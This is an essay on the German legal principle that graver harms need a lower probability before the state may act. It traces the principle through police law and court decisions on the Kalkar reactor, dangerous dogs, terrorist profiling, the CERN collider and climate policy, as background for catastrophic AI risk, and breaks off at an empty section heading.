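# The German Je-desto-Formel: lower probability thresholds for graver harms, applied to AI risk

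## How German police law ties the required probability to the severity of harm

The Je-desto-Formel (roughly, "the more, the less") is a principle of German police and public law. The graver a possible harm, the less probable it has to be before the state may find that a danger exists and intervene. Administrative courts apply the rule to ordinary matters such as police custody and polluted groundwater, and in 1978 the Federal Constitutional Court applied it to nuclear power in its Kalkar decision. The rule is relevant to catastrophic AI risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes mass death, human extinction or a comparable irreversible loss, because the harm would be extreme and experts disagree widely about its probability.

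German police law is the law of averting dangers. It governs the uniformed police and the ordinary authorities that deal with problems such as noise at night or people about to lose their homes. A general clause in the German states' police acts lets these authorities take the measures needed against a danger when no more specific power applies. Ibler (2013), in *Gefahrenverdacht und polizeiliche Generalklausel*, gives the settled definition of danger (Gefahr): a situation that, if left to run its course, will with sufficient probability harm a protected interest in the foreseeable future. The protected interests are public security and public order. Public security covers individual rights, the legal order as a whole and the working of state institutions. Public order means the unwritten rules that prevailing opinion considers indispensable to living together.

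A clause this broad is in tension with the principle that statutes must tell citizens when the state may intrude on them. According to Ibler, it satisfies that principle only because lawyers read "danger" as requiring a sufficient probability of harm, and because further rules guide that judgement. The Je-desto-Formel is the main one, so it limits state power as well as extending it.

### From the Prussian clause to the federal courts

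The clause goes back to the General Land Law for the Prussian States of 1794, which charged the police with keeping public peace, security and order and with averting impending dangers. Seewald's *Polizei- und Sicherheitsrecht* lists an 1808 ordinance that extended their role to general welfare, including popular education. The Prussian Higher Administrative Court held the police to the narrower 1794 tasks in its Kreuzberg judgment of 14 June 1882. Huber's *Risk Decisions in German Constitutional and Administrative Law* recounts that the Berlin police had banned buildings that would spoil the view of a monument to the wars against Napoleon, and had refused a landowner permission to build a four-storey house. The landowner sued and won, because preserving a view had nothing to do with averting danger.

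The Kreuzberg judgment settled what the police are for. *Das technische Risiko als Rechtsproblem*, a 1981 lecture by Marburger, traces the definition of danger to three Prussian judgments and to the Federal Administrative Court, West Germany's highest administrative court. It cites no Prussian judgment for the sliding threshold, which requires less probability for graver harms. Its authorities for that rule from before 1978 are federal decisions published in 1970, 1973 and 1974. *Gefahr und allgemeines Lebensrisiko* (Wallenfels, 2023) cites a 1974 judgment about police custody, BVerwGE 45, 51, for both the definition (page 57) and the rule (page 61). Huber illustrates the rule with another federal case, BVerwGE 47, 31, about the search of a flat in a student dormitory. On this evidence, the definition comes from Prussian case law, and the sliding threshold was part of federal case law by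 the early 1970s.

### The test, step by step

An authority that relies on the general clause first considers the interest at stake and its rank. Ibler ranks interests by how strongly the law protects them, which depends on whether the constitution or only an ordinary statute guarantees them and whether violations lead to criminal penalties, fines or civil claims. Huber places life above freedom of movement, and human dignity above freedom of assembly.

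The police must then forecast whether harm is likely. They must establish the facts with all the means they have, and base the forecast on what they know, what a proper inquiry would have told them, expert knowledge and general experience. The forecast is judged as of the time of the decision. If officers inquired and reasoned properly, there was a danger in law even if it later emerges that the harm was never likely (an *Anscheinsgefahr*, or apparent danger). There was no danger in law if an officer culpably imagined the threat without adequate facts. Courts review all of this in full. VGH München's *Beschluss v. 29.04.2024* (2024), an order of the Bavarian Higher Administrative Court about fuel in groundwater, gives the authority no margin of judgment on whether harm is sufficiently probable.

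The meaning of "probable" is less settled than the definition suggests. Wallenfels follows the police-law scholar Ralf Poscher, who bases judgements of danger on relative frequencies in a class of events. An engineer, for example, can judge whether bridges of a certain design tend to collapse by looking at their typical wear and load. To judge one particular bridge, the engineer narrows the class, say to bridges of that design on porous ground. Nell (1983), in *Wahrscheinlichkeitsurteile in juristischen Entscheidungen*, compares this statistical concept with logical and subjective ones and develops a "normative-subjective" concept, a degree of belief constrained by coherence and by Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. The choice of concept hardly matters for bridges, but an unprecedented event has no past cases to count, so a constrained degree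 of belief may be the only probability available.

The police need not be certain that harm will occur, but a bare possibility or speculation is normally not enough. As Ibler states the rule, the more valuable the interest and the greater the threatened harm, the more readily the police may treat the harm as sufficiently probable. For minor interests and small harms, the required probability is higher, and a mere nuisance is not a danger under the general clause. Marburger concludes that, in exceptional cases, even a remote possibility of harm can be enough.

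*Fundstellensammlung Polizeirecht*, a digest of police-law cases (Arzt, Beger and colleagues, 2026), reports a 2016 judgment in which the Higher Administrative Court in Bremen struck down a ban on carrying glass bottles. The judges accepted that serious harm lowers the required probability, but they insisted on some probability in every case and did not find it in the link between carrying a bottle and injuring someone.

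Legislatures also change the threshold by writing special powers that take precedence over the general clause. In Baden-Württemberg, the police may detain a person to prevent a disturbance only if the disturbance is substantial and imminent. They may check identities on much weaker grounds, for instance at a place where, in their experience, offenders hide or arrange crimes.

In Seewald's examination scheme for Bavarian law, the examiner establishes the danger early on, then considers the authority's discretion and the person it may act against, and only then asks whether the measure is proportionate, meaning suitable, necessary and not excessive. A finding of danger therefore permits the authority to act but does not yet justify any particular measure.

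### When the authority only suspects a danger

The police often have facts that point to a danger but know they cannot yet call the harm sufficiently probable. German lawyers call this suspicion of danger (Gefahrenverdacht). The police may know too little about the situation itself, as with an anonymous bomb threat, or lack experience of how such situations develop. Nobody disputes that they may then make inquiries that don't interfere with anyone's rights, but intrusive measures, such as drilling for samples on private land or cordoning off a building, are disputed.

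Most courts and scholars apply the general clause to suspected dangers. Huber gives two of their reasons: a suspicion differs from a danger only in its lower degree of probability, and authorities would otherwise have to wait until damage occurred. But this majority generally limits authorities to clarifying the situation and taking provisional safeguards. That limit can still allow severe measures. In one case Huber describes, officials suspected that a farmer had fed hormones to a flock of calves. The Federal Court of Justice considered slaughtering the calves lawful because there was no other way to find out, even though their feed turned out to have been lawful.

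The Higher Administrative Court in Mannheim took the opposite view in 2012, and Ibler agrees with it. On this view, the clause requires that a harm be sufficiently probable, not just that it might be, and extending the clause by analogy would create a power to intrude that no parliament has granted. Legislatures have in any case been writing specific powers for cases of suspected danger. The Federal Soil Protection Act, for example, lets authorities order investigations when there are concrete signs that land is contaminated.

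Ibler thinks the police could still act against a sudden threat, because under the Je-desto-Formel an unclear situation already counts as a danger if the possible harm is grave enough. This is convincing for bomb threats, but less convincing where the authority cannot estimate the probability at all, since even a low threshold needs an estimate to compare with it. For harms too uncertain to count as dangers, German law has the separate category of precaution (Vorsorge), which normally needs its own basis in statute.

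### The rule as a formula

The rule can be written as simple arithmetic, though only as an illustration, because the courts set no numbers. Let *p* be the probability of the harm, *S* its size and *k* a constant. The authority may act when

*p* × *S* ≥ *k*, which is the same as *p* ≥ *k*/*S*.

If one death is the unit of harm and *k* is 0.5, the threshold is 50% for one death, 5% for ten deaths, and 0.05%, or one in 2,000, for 1,000 deaths.

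This formula is more definite than the rule. Marburger describes technical risk as the product of probability and harm, and Nell writes of an "inverse proportionality" between the two, which fits *k*/*S*. But "the graver, the less probable" only requires that the threshold fall as the harm grows. Dividing *k* by the square root of *S* would also meet that requirement, and would put the threshold for 1,000 deaths at about 1.6%, some thirty times higher. A single value of *k* also cannot serve for every interest. A stolen bicycle is worth far less than half a death, so even a certain theft would never count as a danger, although police law plainly protects property. Finally, *k*/*S* approaches zero as *S* grows, whereas the Bremen judges always required some probability.

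Cost-benefit analysis also weighs probability against severity, but it includes the cost of acting, *C*, in the same calculation. If a measure would prevent the harm entirely, it is worth taking when *p* × *S* exceeds *C*, so the probability threshold is *C*/*S* and changes with each measure. Suppose there is a 0.05% chance that a hall will collapse on 1,000 people. With *k* at 0.5, that is a danger under police law, whatever the response would cost. A cost-benefit analyst would assess closing the hall for an evening's inspection separately from demolishing it, and might reach different answers. Police lawyers can also distinguish between the two measures, but they do so after they have established a danger, when they assess proportionality. The inspection would probably pass that test, and the demolition would fail if an inspection were enough.

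Marburger reports a view among writers on nuclear law that authorities must avert dangers whatever the expense, and may weigh expense against benefit only when taking precautions against risks below the danger threshold. He agrees for clear dangers, but argues that risk and danger differ only in degree. In the grey area between them, he says, the cost of further safety already helps to decide where the limit lies, with safety prevailing in doubt. Nell brings the concept of danger even closer to cost-benefit reasoning by making it part of a general weighing of consequences, modelled on the maximisation of expected utility.

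Wallenfels finds that the formula does not properly account for the benefits of whatever causes the harm. Fireworks injure people every New Year's Eve, and broken glass from every street carnival cuts feet and punctures tyres. The harm is almost certain and far from trivial, yet the authorities do not ban the festivities. City trees drop branches, and courts expect the neighbours to accept this. Judges often call such hazards general life risks (allgemeine Lebensrisiken), which everyone has to accept, but they do not always agree on which hazards qualify. In 2010 the administrative court in Cologne regarded drinking from glass bottles in public as ordinary and accepted. In 2012 the higher court for North Rhine-Westphalia found a danger and upheld a ban on carrying glass bottles.

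Wallenfels argues that the Je-desto-Formel is decisive on its own only where the law plainly disapproves of the risk, as when someone plays with fire in another person's building. Elsewhere, the benefit of an activity can make its risk acceptable. Where a risk has long had both social and legal approval, that tradition largely displaces the formula, except where the state's constitutional duty to protect people requires more. The objection is sound and applies to *k*/*S*, which has a term for the harm but none for the activity's benefit.

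Critics also object that the formula suggests a precision that legal forecasts lack. Ibler calls the value of an interest and the extent of a harm "measurable quantities", but no one has a scale for measuring the value of dignity or health. Marburger argues that no quantitative criterion can determine whether danger from a technical plant begins at a yearly probability of one in 100,000, one in a million or one in ten million; this requires a value judgement. Nell discusses the problem under the old maxim *iudex non calculat*, the judge does not calculate.

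The rule is usually defended as only ordering cases, which works when one case is at least as bad as the other in both harm and probability. If a 1% chance of one death is enough for a danger, the same chance of ten deaths must be enough too, and an authority that decides otherwise has to explain itself. Used in this way, the rule needs no numbers and gives a reviewing court something to check, which is why Ibler values it. But when one case has the graver harm and the other the higher probability, ranking them requires a rate of exchange between the two. Whether a 0.1% chance of 1,000 deaths is a stronger case for action than a 10% chance of one death depends on that rate, as does any comparison of a very grave but very improbable harm with an ordinary danger. The formula supplies such a rate, but the courts have never set one.

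## The 1978 Kalkar decision on the fast-breeder reactor

On 18 December 1972, two ministries of North Rhine-Westphalia issued a first partial permit for SNR-300, a nuclear power station at Kalkar on the lower Rhine. SNR-300 was a prototype fast breeder, a reactor that generates power while turning uranium into plutonium that can later serve as fuel. The permit approved the site and the basic design. A farmer who lived a kilometre away sued in February 1973 to overturn it, and lost in the Düsseldorf administrative court that October.

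On appeal, the state's higher administrative court doubted that the statute behind the permit was constitutional. Section 7 of the Atomic Energy Act let authorities license a reactor if, among other conditions, the operator took the precautions against damage that the state of science and technology required. The judges thought this clause was too general for a decision as consequential as licensing breeders. They expected breeders to bring stocks and transports of plutonium, waste with a half-life of 24,390 years, and more surveillance than a free society could accept. In their view, only parliament could take responsibility for such consequences, and it had to do so expressly. Only the Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht) can strike down an Act of Parliament, so the judges stayed the appeal in August 1977 and referred section 7 to it.

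The farmer supported the referral and added that a serious accident at Kalkar could cause more than 40,000 cases of lung cancer from inhaled plutonium alone. Yet the Act, the farmer argued, did not specify whether the necessary precautions depended on how probable an accident was or on how severe it would be.

The court unanimously upheld section 7 on 8 August 1978. Donald Kommers's English translation, *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), contains extracts from the decision, and *【快滋生反應器核電廠案】判決* (1978) contains the whole text in Chinese. The judges agreed that parliament itself must make the basic choice for or against nuclear power, because that choice affects citizens' lives so deeply. But they found that parliament had already made it in the Atomic Energy Act, which covered breeders from the start. They held that parliament did not have to state in the Act that it accepted every possible consequence.

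### Three statements about probability

The decision contains three statements about probability that are easy to run together. They address different people and have different effects.

The Bundesverfassungsgericht read the Atomic Energy Act as allowing a reactor licence only if the probability of an accident is as low as possible, and lower still the graver the kind and consequences of the harm. Under this rule, the Je-desto-Formel, precaution depends on both probability and severity. In police law, the formula sets the lowest probability of harm at which an authority may step in. Under the Atomic Energy Act, nobody may build a reactor without a licence, so the formula sets the highest probability at which the authority may grant one. The judges derived the rule from the purpose of the Act while explaining why section 7 was precise enough. They did not present it as a general constitutional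 principle.

The statement about parliament's duty to protect does rest on the constitution. According to the Bundesverfassungsgericht, fundamental rights not only shield citizens from the state but also oblige it to make rules that keep dangers to those rights from arising. Whether and when it must legislate, and what the rules must contain, depend on the kind, closeness and extent of the possible danger, the rank of the interest at stake and the rules already in force. A nuclear accident would be so grave that even a remote probability of one triggers this duty. People who quote the passage often leave out the next step. The judges assumed for argument's sake that nobody could rule out such a small danger from breeders, and held that section 7 would still not breach the duty for that reason alone. Parliament must therefore act on a remote probability of catastrophe, but its measures may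 fall well short of a ban.

The court's statement on residual risk limits that obligation. Parliament need not guarantee absolute safety, because people learn about technical hazards from experience, which can always turn out to be incomplete. Demanding certainty would misjudge the limits of human knowledge and rule out almost every official approval of technology. Estimates based on "practical reason" have to suffice. An authority may license a plant only if, by the current state of science and technology, damage is practically excluded. The remaining uncertainty is inescapable, and all citizens must bear it as a socially acceptable burden. The judges distinguished this residual risk from "residual damage". The Act does not allow a plant to cause even minor harm to its neighbours in normal operation, but it accepts that an accident remains conceivable.

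The six headnotes that summarise the decision include the statement that citizens must put up with some residual nuclear risk, but not the lower probability threshold for graver harms.

Together, the statements also keep the threshold from falling so close to zero, as *k*/*S* does, that any conceivable catastrophe is enough to forbid an activity. Practical reason sets a minimum probability below which citizens cannot demand protection. The judges gave no number for this minimum and did not say whether it falls as the possible harm increases. The licensing rule suggests that it should, in which case "practically excluded" would mean something much stricter for a molten reactor core than for a leaking pump.

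### What the court left to parliament

The appeal judges had worried less about accidents than about the possible political consequences of a plutonium economy. The Constitutional Court refused to judge that forecast, because no evidence could settle it and the appeal judges admitted they could not say whether it was right. Where a situation is unavoidably uncertain, the court held, the choice belongs first of all to parliament and the government. Courts should not substitute their own assessment, because there is no legal standard for making one. It also mattered that Kalkar was a prototype, and that a decision on using breeders on an industrial scale would come in the 1990s at the earliest.

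In exchange, parliament must keep its decision under review. If developments it could not foresee cast serious doubt on the basis of a law, the constitution may oblige parliament to examine whether the law can stand. All state bodies must make every effort to recognise possible dangers early. If signs emerge that the feared dangers have some probability, parliament may have to legislate again.

The decision weakens this duty by leaving it primarily to the political bodies to judge whether such signs exist. Ernst Benda, then the court's president, had not sat on the Kalkar case but discussed the duty in a lecture printed in *Technische Risiken und Recht* (Benda, Joschek and colleagues, 1981). He pointed to a January 1981 case about noise at Düsseldorf airport. The complainants lost, but the court thought that citizens might, in an extreme case, complain directly about parliament's failure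 to improve a law.

### A moving standard instead of fixed limits

The farmer wanted parliament to write the limits of acceptable risk into the Act. The court held that this would protect people less well. It compared three ways of tying law to technology. A statute can refer to the generally recognised rules of technology. Officials then need only find out what most practitioners think, but the law lags behind new developments. A statute can also refer to the state of technology, which keeps the standard up to date with the latest technical developments but draws officials into disputes between experts. The Atomic Energy Act goes further by referring to the state of science and technology. The operator must take whatever precautions the latest scientific knowledge shows to be necessary, and if engineers cannot yet build them, the authority must refuse the licence.

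The judges called this a dynamic protection of fundamental rights. A limit fixed in 1959 would have reflected the knowledge of 1959 until parliament amended it, while an authority can tighten its requirements as soon as researchers discover a new way for a reactor to fail. A plant's risk also depends on many interacting factors, from its site and materials to the behaviour of its staff, so separate limits could miss a dangerous combination.

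Section 7 also let the nuclear authorities refuse a permit to an applicant who met all the statutory conditions. This was unusual, because German law normally gives such an applicant a right to the permit. The court accepted this power because the hazards were so great, and experience with them so limited, that circumstances might arise which the conditions did not anticipate.

The drawback of this flexibility is that an authority decides how much residual risk the public bears. Benda reports Rudolf Lukes's objection that the courts had in effect reduced "science and technology" to science. Benda saw the danger in this, since knowledge is never complete and one can always postulate a further safety requirement, including some that nobody could build or pay for. On his account, practical reason limits such demands.

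### Where the probabilities came from

Benda thought that the everyday experience police officers rely on is not enough for complex plants, which require extrapolating the probability of an accident. The court likewise said that forecasts of harm rest largely on how often similar things have happened before, and that parliament has to rely on simulated sequences of events where there is too little experience.

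Reactor engineers construct such sequences by starting with a fault, such as a broken cooling pipe, and asking whether each successive safety system will work. They estimate the failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies from operating records and multiply them along each path that ends in a meltdown. In an invented example, a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and the emergency cooling fails once in every 1,000 attempts, so that path leads to a meltdown once in a million years. This calculation assumes that the two failures are independent. If an earthquake can both break the pipe and cut power to the pumps, the true rate of meltdowns is much higher.

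The German reactor risk study of 1979 applied this method to Biblis B, a conventional pressurised-water reactor, and estimated the probability of a core meltdown at about one in 10,000 per year. A second phase, published in 1989, put it at about three in 100,000, without counting emergency measures by the staff. The judges had neither figure in 1978, and neither is for a breeder. At one in 10,000 per year, 20 such reactors running for 40 years each would have about an 8% chance of at least one meltdown. The containment building may prevent a meltdown from causing a disaster outside the plant, so engineers must also estimate the chance that it holds. Someone must then use practical reason to judge whether the resulting probability is low enough for a disaster to count as "practically excluded".

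### The dispute over residual risk

Benda defended the result, arguing that there is no fundamental right to a life without risk but that citizens are entitled to have the state keep risk to a minimum. He was less satisfied with the test of practical reason, because drawing the line between risks that call for precaution and those that people must accept is a value judgement, and practical reason gives no sure boundary. The court also did not say whether cost may count. Benda thought cost could help set the point at which residual risk begins, but could not decide whether a precaution is scientifically necessary.

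He took seriously the legal scholar Hasso Hofmann's objection about nuclear waste, that the state may not expose later generations to greater hazards than it may impose on the living. The court's phrase about burdens that all citizens must bear fits people who share in the electricity and can vote on the policy, but it fits badly for later generations, who will inherit only the waste.

The nuclear accident at Fukushima in March 2011 revived the argument. In *A Farewell to Residual Risk*, Kersten (2012) draws on the sociologist Ulrich Beck's idea of a "risk contract" in industrial societies, under which people accept a hazard if technology can control it, or if someone will compensate them when it cannot. A nuclear disaster may satisfy neither condition. Kersten objects that politicians use language that hides this remaining risk. His example is the 2011 law that sped up Germany's exit from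 nuclear power. Its preamble included a promise to give nuclear safety "absolute priority", although the law allowed some reactors to run until the end of 2022 with their residual risk unchanged.

Fukushima also exposed a weakness in the calculations. A German ethics commission, whose findings Kersten summarises, noted that the accident began with events the reactor's designers had not planned for, and that technical risk assessments can rest on wrong assumptions about, for example, the maximum height of a tsunami. This is the most serious difficulty with the court's concept of residual risk, which covers both accidents that engineers have studied and found extremely improbable and accidents that nobody has thought of or that a false assumption has hidden. There are grounds for asking citizens to accept the studied accidents. The others may seem "inescapable" only because nobody has looked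 hard enough, and in that case the duty to recognise dangers early ought to come first.

The constitution requires the state to reassess risks as experience grows. Kersten reads this as allowing parliament to judge a known risk differently after Fukushima without proof that the risk itself had changed. He considers both the nuclear exit and the ten-year delay constitutional, and he does not conclude that the Kalkar approach failed. The court later found the law largely compatible with the constitution in its *Urteil des Ersten Senats vom 6. Dezember 2016* (2016).

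Supporters of nuclear power cite the same passage of Kalkar. *Ist der Atomausstieg verfassungswidrig* (2018), a leaflet by the pro-nuclear association Nuklearia, quotes it under a heading stating that Germany may not ban nuclear energy arbitrarily. The passage does not support that claim. It explains why parliament may permit a technology that is not absolutely safe, and leaves parliament free to decide that the remaining risk is too high.

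### What became of the plant

The decision upheld the Act but did not settle whether the reactor should run. Four months later, on 14 December 1978, the agenda of the Deutscher Bundestag's *125. Sitzung* (1978) included an opposition motion on SNR-300 and a motion from the governing parties about a commission of inquiry. The commission obtained a risk study of the breeder, and in 1982 parliament dropped its reservations about operating the plant. Builders finished it in the mid-1980s, but the government of North Rhine-Westphalia, which had meanwhile turned against the project, then withheld the remaining permits.

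SNR-300 never received nuclear fuel. The companies involved in the case had estimated the total investment at about 2.9 billion marks if the plant was ready by the end of 1983. The project had cost about seven billion by the time the federal government announced its end in March 1991. A Dutch investor later bought the site and turned it into an amusement park.

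## How courts limited and extended the rule, 1985 to 2021

The Kalkar judges required precautions against nuclear accidents, but did not say how much an authority had to know about a harm before it was required to guard against it. The Federal Administrative Court addressed that question on 19 December 1985, in a dispute over a pressurised-water reactor planned at Wyhl, on the upper Rhine. Neighbours had sued over the first partial permit, and in 1977 the administrative court in Freiburg overturned it because the plans included no shield against a bursting pressure vessel. The higher court in Mannheim reversed that ruling in 1982, and the Federal Administrative Court upheld the reversal.

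The neighbours lost, but the judges read the Atomic Energy Act's duty of precaution (Vorsorge) broadly. An authority must consider possible harms that do not yet count as a danger because current knowledge neither confirms nor rules out the causal link. It may not rely on engineers' practical experience alone, but must also consider theoretical calculations and make cautious assumptions where knowledge is incomplete. The judges left the assessment of such risks to the executive and limited the courts to checking whether it had inquired properly. In ordinary police law, by contrast, courts review the whole forecast.

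Wyhl thus extended protection to harms that the Je-desto-Formel could not cover, but did not classify them as dangers. Hartmann (2012), in *Gefahrenabwehr und Gefahrenvorsorge*, adopts the court's term for them, *Besorgnispotenzial* (potential for concern), and explains why severity alone does not make them dangers. An officer who suspects a bomb in a suitcase lacks a fact that somebody can find out, but with a new technology, or an ecosystem prone to sudden changes, the missing knowledge may not exist anywhere. The authority then has no basis for a forecast, and so no probability to compare with even a very low threshold.

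Hartmann concludes that danger and precaution differ in kind, whereas Marburger thought they differed only in degree. Hartmann's distinction is convincing for a reactor type that nobody has built, but it is harder to apply to a technology that has operated for a few years, because the available experience may be too limited.

### Dangerous dogs and the role of parliament

In June 2000, two dogs killed a six-year-old boy in Hamburg, and the German states hurried to restrict breeds they considered aggressive. Lower Saxony's government issued a regulation under its general police powers, without a new Act of parliament. On 3 July 2002, the Federal Administrative Court declared essential parts of the regulation void. Four months later, Landtag Rheinland-Pfalz's *Rechtmäßigkeit der Kampfundeverordnung* (2002), an opinion by the research service of another state's parliament, examined dog rules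 in light of the ruling.

A police regulation covers a whole class of cases, so it requires an "abstract danger", meaning a type of behaviour or condition that typically leads to harm with sufficient probability. A "concrete danger" concerns one particular situation. The court did not think a dog's breed was enough to establish an abstract danger, because experts disagreed about how much aggression depends on breed and how much on training, the owner and the way the dog is kept. The government therefore had only a suspicion about these breeds, which is not enough for a regulation under general police powers.

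The judges kept the Je-desto-Formel and did not require a complete scientific explanation. As Hartmann reads the judgment, an authority can rely on experience or statistics about what tends to happen, even if nobody understands why. On that reasoning, sound figures showing that one breed injured people far more often than others could have supported the regulation, whatever the cause.

Where such knowledge is missing, the court held, only the legislature may create a basis for restricting people's rights in order to reduce a risk. How much uncertain risk the public should accept, and how much freedom it should give up to reduce that risk, is a political choice. Parliament usually makes it by passing a statute that requires precaution as well as the averting of danger, as it has done for nuclear power, industrial pollution, genetic engineering and soil protection. The Bundesverfassungsgericht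 summarised the ruling in the same way in 2004, when it reviewed a federal Act of 2001 on dangerous dogs, saying that limits of this kind need a decision by parliament in a special law. It upheld the Act's ban on importing certain breeds, although experts still disagreed about the importance of breed and much the same state of knowledge had been too weak to support a police regulation. It also told parliament to keep the evidence under review.

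Later courts applied the distinction to much smaller harms. The city of Konstanz banned people from bringing glass drinking containers to the shore of Lake Constance, but had no reliable figures on litter, injuries or damage. The higher court in Mannheim struck down the ban in 2012. It accepted that a fairly remote possibility of harm can be enough when the threatened interest is especially valuable, provided the harm is not so rare and atypical that an impartial observer would have no reason to expect it. Hartmann thinks the Mannheim judges were stricter than the 2002 judgment required.

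### A minimum even for terrorism

After it emerged that some of the attackers of 11 September 2001 had lived in Germany, the police began searching for "sleepers", terrorists who live inconspicuously until they strike. They used electronic profiling (*Rasterfahndung*), which searches large collections of personal data for people who match a profile. The profile here was male students or former students aged 18 to 40, of Muslim faith and with links to certain countries. In North Rhine-Westphalia alone, public offices and universities handed over about 5.2 million records, of which 11,004 matched. The nationwide search found no sleepers.

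The state's police act allowed profiling only to avert a present danger to the state or to someone's life, limb or liberty. The Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Beschluss des Ersten Senats vom 4. April 2006* (2006) records how a local court in Düsseldorf found such a danger. The judge conceded that nobody could predict an imminent attack with certainty, but thought one might come at any time. The judge then applied the Je-desto-Formel, reasoning that a lower probability was enough because the attackers had been willing to kill thousands. The judge also mentioned 42 people in the state whom the police suspected of supporting or having contact with Osama bin Laden's network.

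A Moroccan student at the University of Duisburg won a complaint before the Federal Constitutional Court. In its *Order of the First Senate of 4 April 2006* (2006), the court upheld the police act but found that the lower courts had misapplied it. It held that even for exceptionally weighty interests, "the requirement of sufficient probability cannot be dispensed with". The forecast must also rest on specific facts, such as signs that someone is preparing an attack. Neither a general threat that had persisted since September 2001 nor international tension met this standard.

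The decision also made the probability threshold depend on the weight of the state's interference and its prospects of success, as well as on the size of the harm. The judges treated profiling as a serious interference because it covered millions of people who had given no cause for suspicion, linked sensitive data such as religion, and could stigmatise Muslims. In the formula *k*/*S*, *k* therefore rises with the intrusiveness of the measure instead of staying constant. This brings the threshold closer to the *C*/*S* of cost-benefit analysis, but the threshold may never fall below the constitutional minimum.

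Parliament could not have solved the problem by rewriting the police act either. The court held that a statute may lower the traditional danger threshold for milder measures, but that profiling on this scale always requires a specific danger. The state's duty to protect people does not change this, because the state may fulfil it only by constitutional means. However, the danger need not be immediate, since profiling would usually come too late if it had to be. It can be a permanent danger, in which harm may occur at any point over a long period, but this too requires sufficient probability and specific facts.

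Six of the eight judges agreed that the lower courts had erred. Justice Haas dissented, relying on what she called "reverse proportionality", another name for the Je-desto-Formel. She considered the intrusion minor, because computers discarded most of the data and the people concerned remained practically anonymous, and she thought the known facts were sufficient. She had a point about sleepers, who are hard to find because they do nothing unusual. But after a major attack, another is always possible and might kill thousands. If that were enough to justify profiling, the police act would no longer limit it.

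### The particle collider and the missing causal path

The most extreme harm alleged before the Constitutional Court was the destruction of the Earth. A German woman living in Zurich feared that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator at the research organisation CERN near Geneva, would produce miniature black holes that would swallow the planet, in the worst case within five years. She wanted the courts to make the government of Germany, a CERN member, press for lower collision energies until somebody had refuted the warnings by experiment. She lost in the administrative courts, and on 18 February 2010 a chamber of the Constitutional Court declined to accept her complaint.

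The Bundesverfassungsgericht (2010) nevertheless restated the Je-desto-Formel as part of the state's duty to protect life and health. The court said that the possibility of a scientific project causing an event of "apocalyptic" proportions must be practically excluded by the current state of science and technology. If a catastrophe could occur in an intelligible way that scientists discuss or cannot entirely rule out, the state must take suitable precautions. If the state is helping to create the risk, it must stop. This goes further than Kalkar, where a remote probability of disaster obliged parliament to act but not to forbid the reactor. The statements did not decide the case, because the complaint failed at an earlier stage.

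The woman's case failed because she had not shown how the experiments could lead to the disaster. The headline of a news report, *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010), exaggerates what the court expected of her. She had to give a coherent account of how the collisions could destroy the Earth, but she did not have to prove that this would happen or give a probability for it.

The judges set minimum standards for such an account. It must address the arguments against it and, in a theoretically advanced field like physics, argue at a professional level. It may not depend on additional assumptions that contradict well-tested knowledge. The complainant had invoked an "atto-quasar" and "superfluidity", but she said herself that nobody had published these ideas or worked them out even in outline. It is also not enough to invent a causal path for the occasion that nobody can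 test independently, because opponents could then stop any research project by devising a warning to fit it.

The complainant argued that the government had to act until the warning was refuted. The Bundesverfassungsgericht rejected this reversal of the burden of proof. Even the minority of scientists who thought a disaster possible claimed only that nobody had disproved their models, which depended on many uncertain premises. Most experts thought those premises impossible. They expected any miniature black holes to evaporate at once. Even if that theory was wrong, they argued, cosmic rays had caused similar collisions in the atmosphere without harm, and dense stars could not exist if such black holes destroyed celestial bodies. These arguments do not all depend on the same theory, so a mistake in one would not defeat the whole safety case.

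In the CERN case, the size of the alleged harm could not make up for the missing causal path. Severity obliges the state to act only once somebody has presented a substantiated warning, and risks without such support count as residual risk. Without this requirement, the authorities could not tell warnings they must investigate from mere prophecies, and anyone could force the state to act by naming a large enough disaster. In Kalkar, nobody disputed that a reactor contains deadly radioactive material, and the question was whether engineers could control it, whereas in the CERN case the parties disputed whether there was any hazard at all.

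The requirement may be unfair to someone who sees a real hazard before other scientists understand how it works. The court partly addressed this by requiring the state to exhaust the available sources of knowledge, consider all defensible scientific findings and have experts analyse the risk. But it left the assessment to the executive, and courts may not choose between scientific theories. A lone critic who cannot persuade the government's experts therefore has little chance in court.

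### Climate change and reliable indications

On 24 March 2021 the Constitutional Court ruled on complaints against Germany's Climate Protection Act of 2019. The complainants, many of them young, lived in Germany, Bangladesh and Nepal. The Act required Germany to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 55% from their 1990 level by 2030 and set yearly limits until then, but did not adequately regulate emissions after 2030. The complainants argued that the required cuts were too small and left most of the burden to later years.

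Article 20a of the constitution obliges the state to protect the natural foundations of life, including for future generations. The court derived from it a special duty of care for the legislature. When causal relationships are scientifically uncertain, the legislature must take account of sufficiently reliable indications that grave or irreversible harm is possible. The duty applies to the legislature, so it gives the police no new powers.

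Uncertainty mattered most in estimating how much carbon dioxide Germany could still emit. The government's environmental advisory council had put the remaining national budget at 6.7 gigatonnes from 2020, to give a two-thirds chance of keeping global warming to 1.75 °C. The judges acknowledged considerable uncertainty in this figure, but used it to examine the Act. They noted that the emissions it permitted would use up most of the budget by 2030. Later governments might then have to restrict people's freedom drastically, because almost every part of life still involved emissions. The court held that the Act violated the complainants' fundamental rights on this ground, and gave parliament until the end of 2022 to regulate reductions after 2030 in more detail.

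Although the complainants won in part, the court found no breach of the state's duty to protect them from climate change itself, because parliament had acted and its measures were not plainly inadequate. Parliament must therefore take a grave harm seriously when there are reliable indications of it, but has considerable choice about how to respond.

The evidence in the climate case was of a different kind from that in the CERN case. Scientists had measured the warming, understood how greenhouse gases cause it and found that it is roughly proportional to total carbon dioxide emissions. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, had reviewed a large body of work by many independent groups. The remaining doubts concerned the size of the carbon budget, the speed of change and the location of tipping points, beyond which parts of the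 climate system may change abruptly. In the CERN case, the doubt was whether the experiment could cause the harm at all, and the complainant's additional theories had not been published. The two decisions are therefore consistent. Scientific uncertainty does not excuse inaction when there is reliable evidence of a hazard, but uncertainty alone is not evidence of one.

### The combined test

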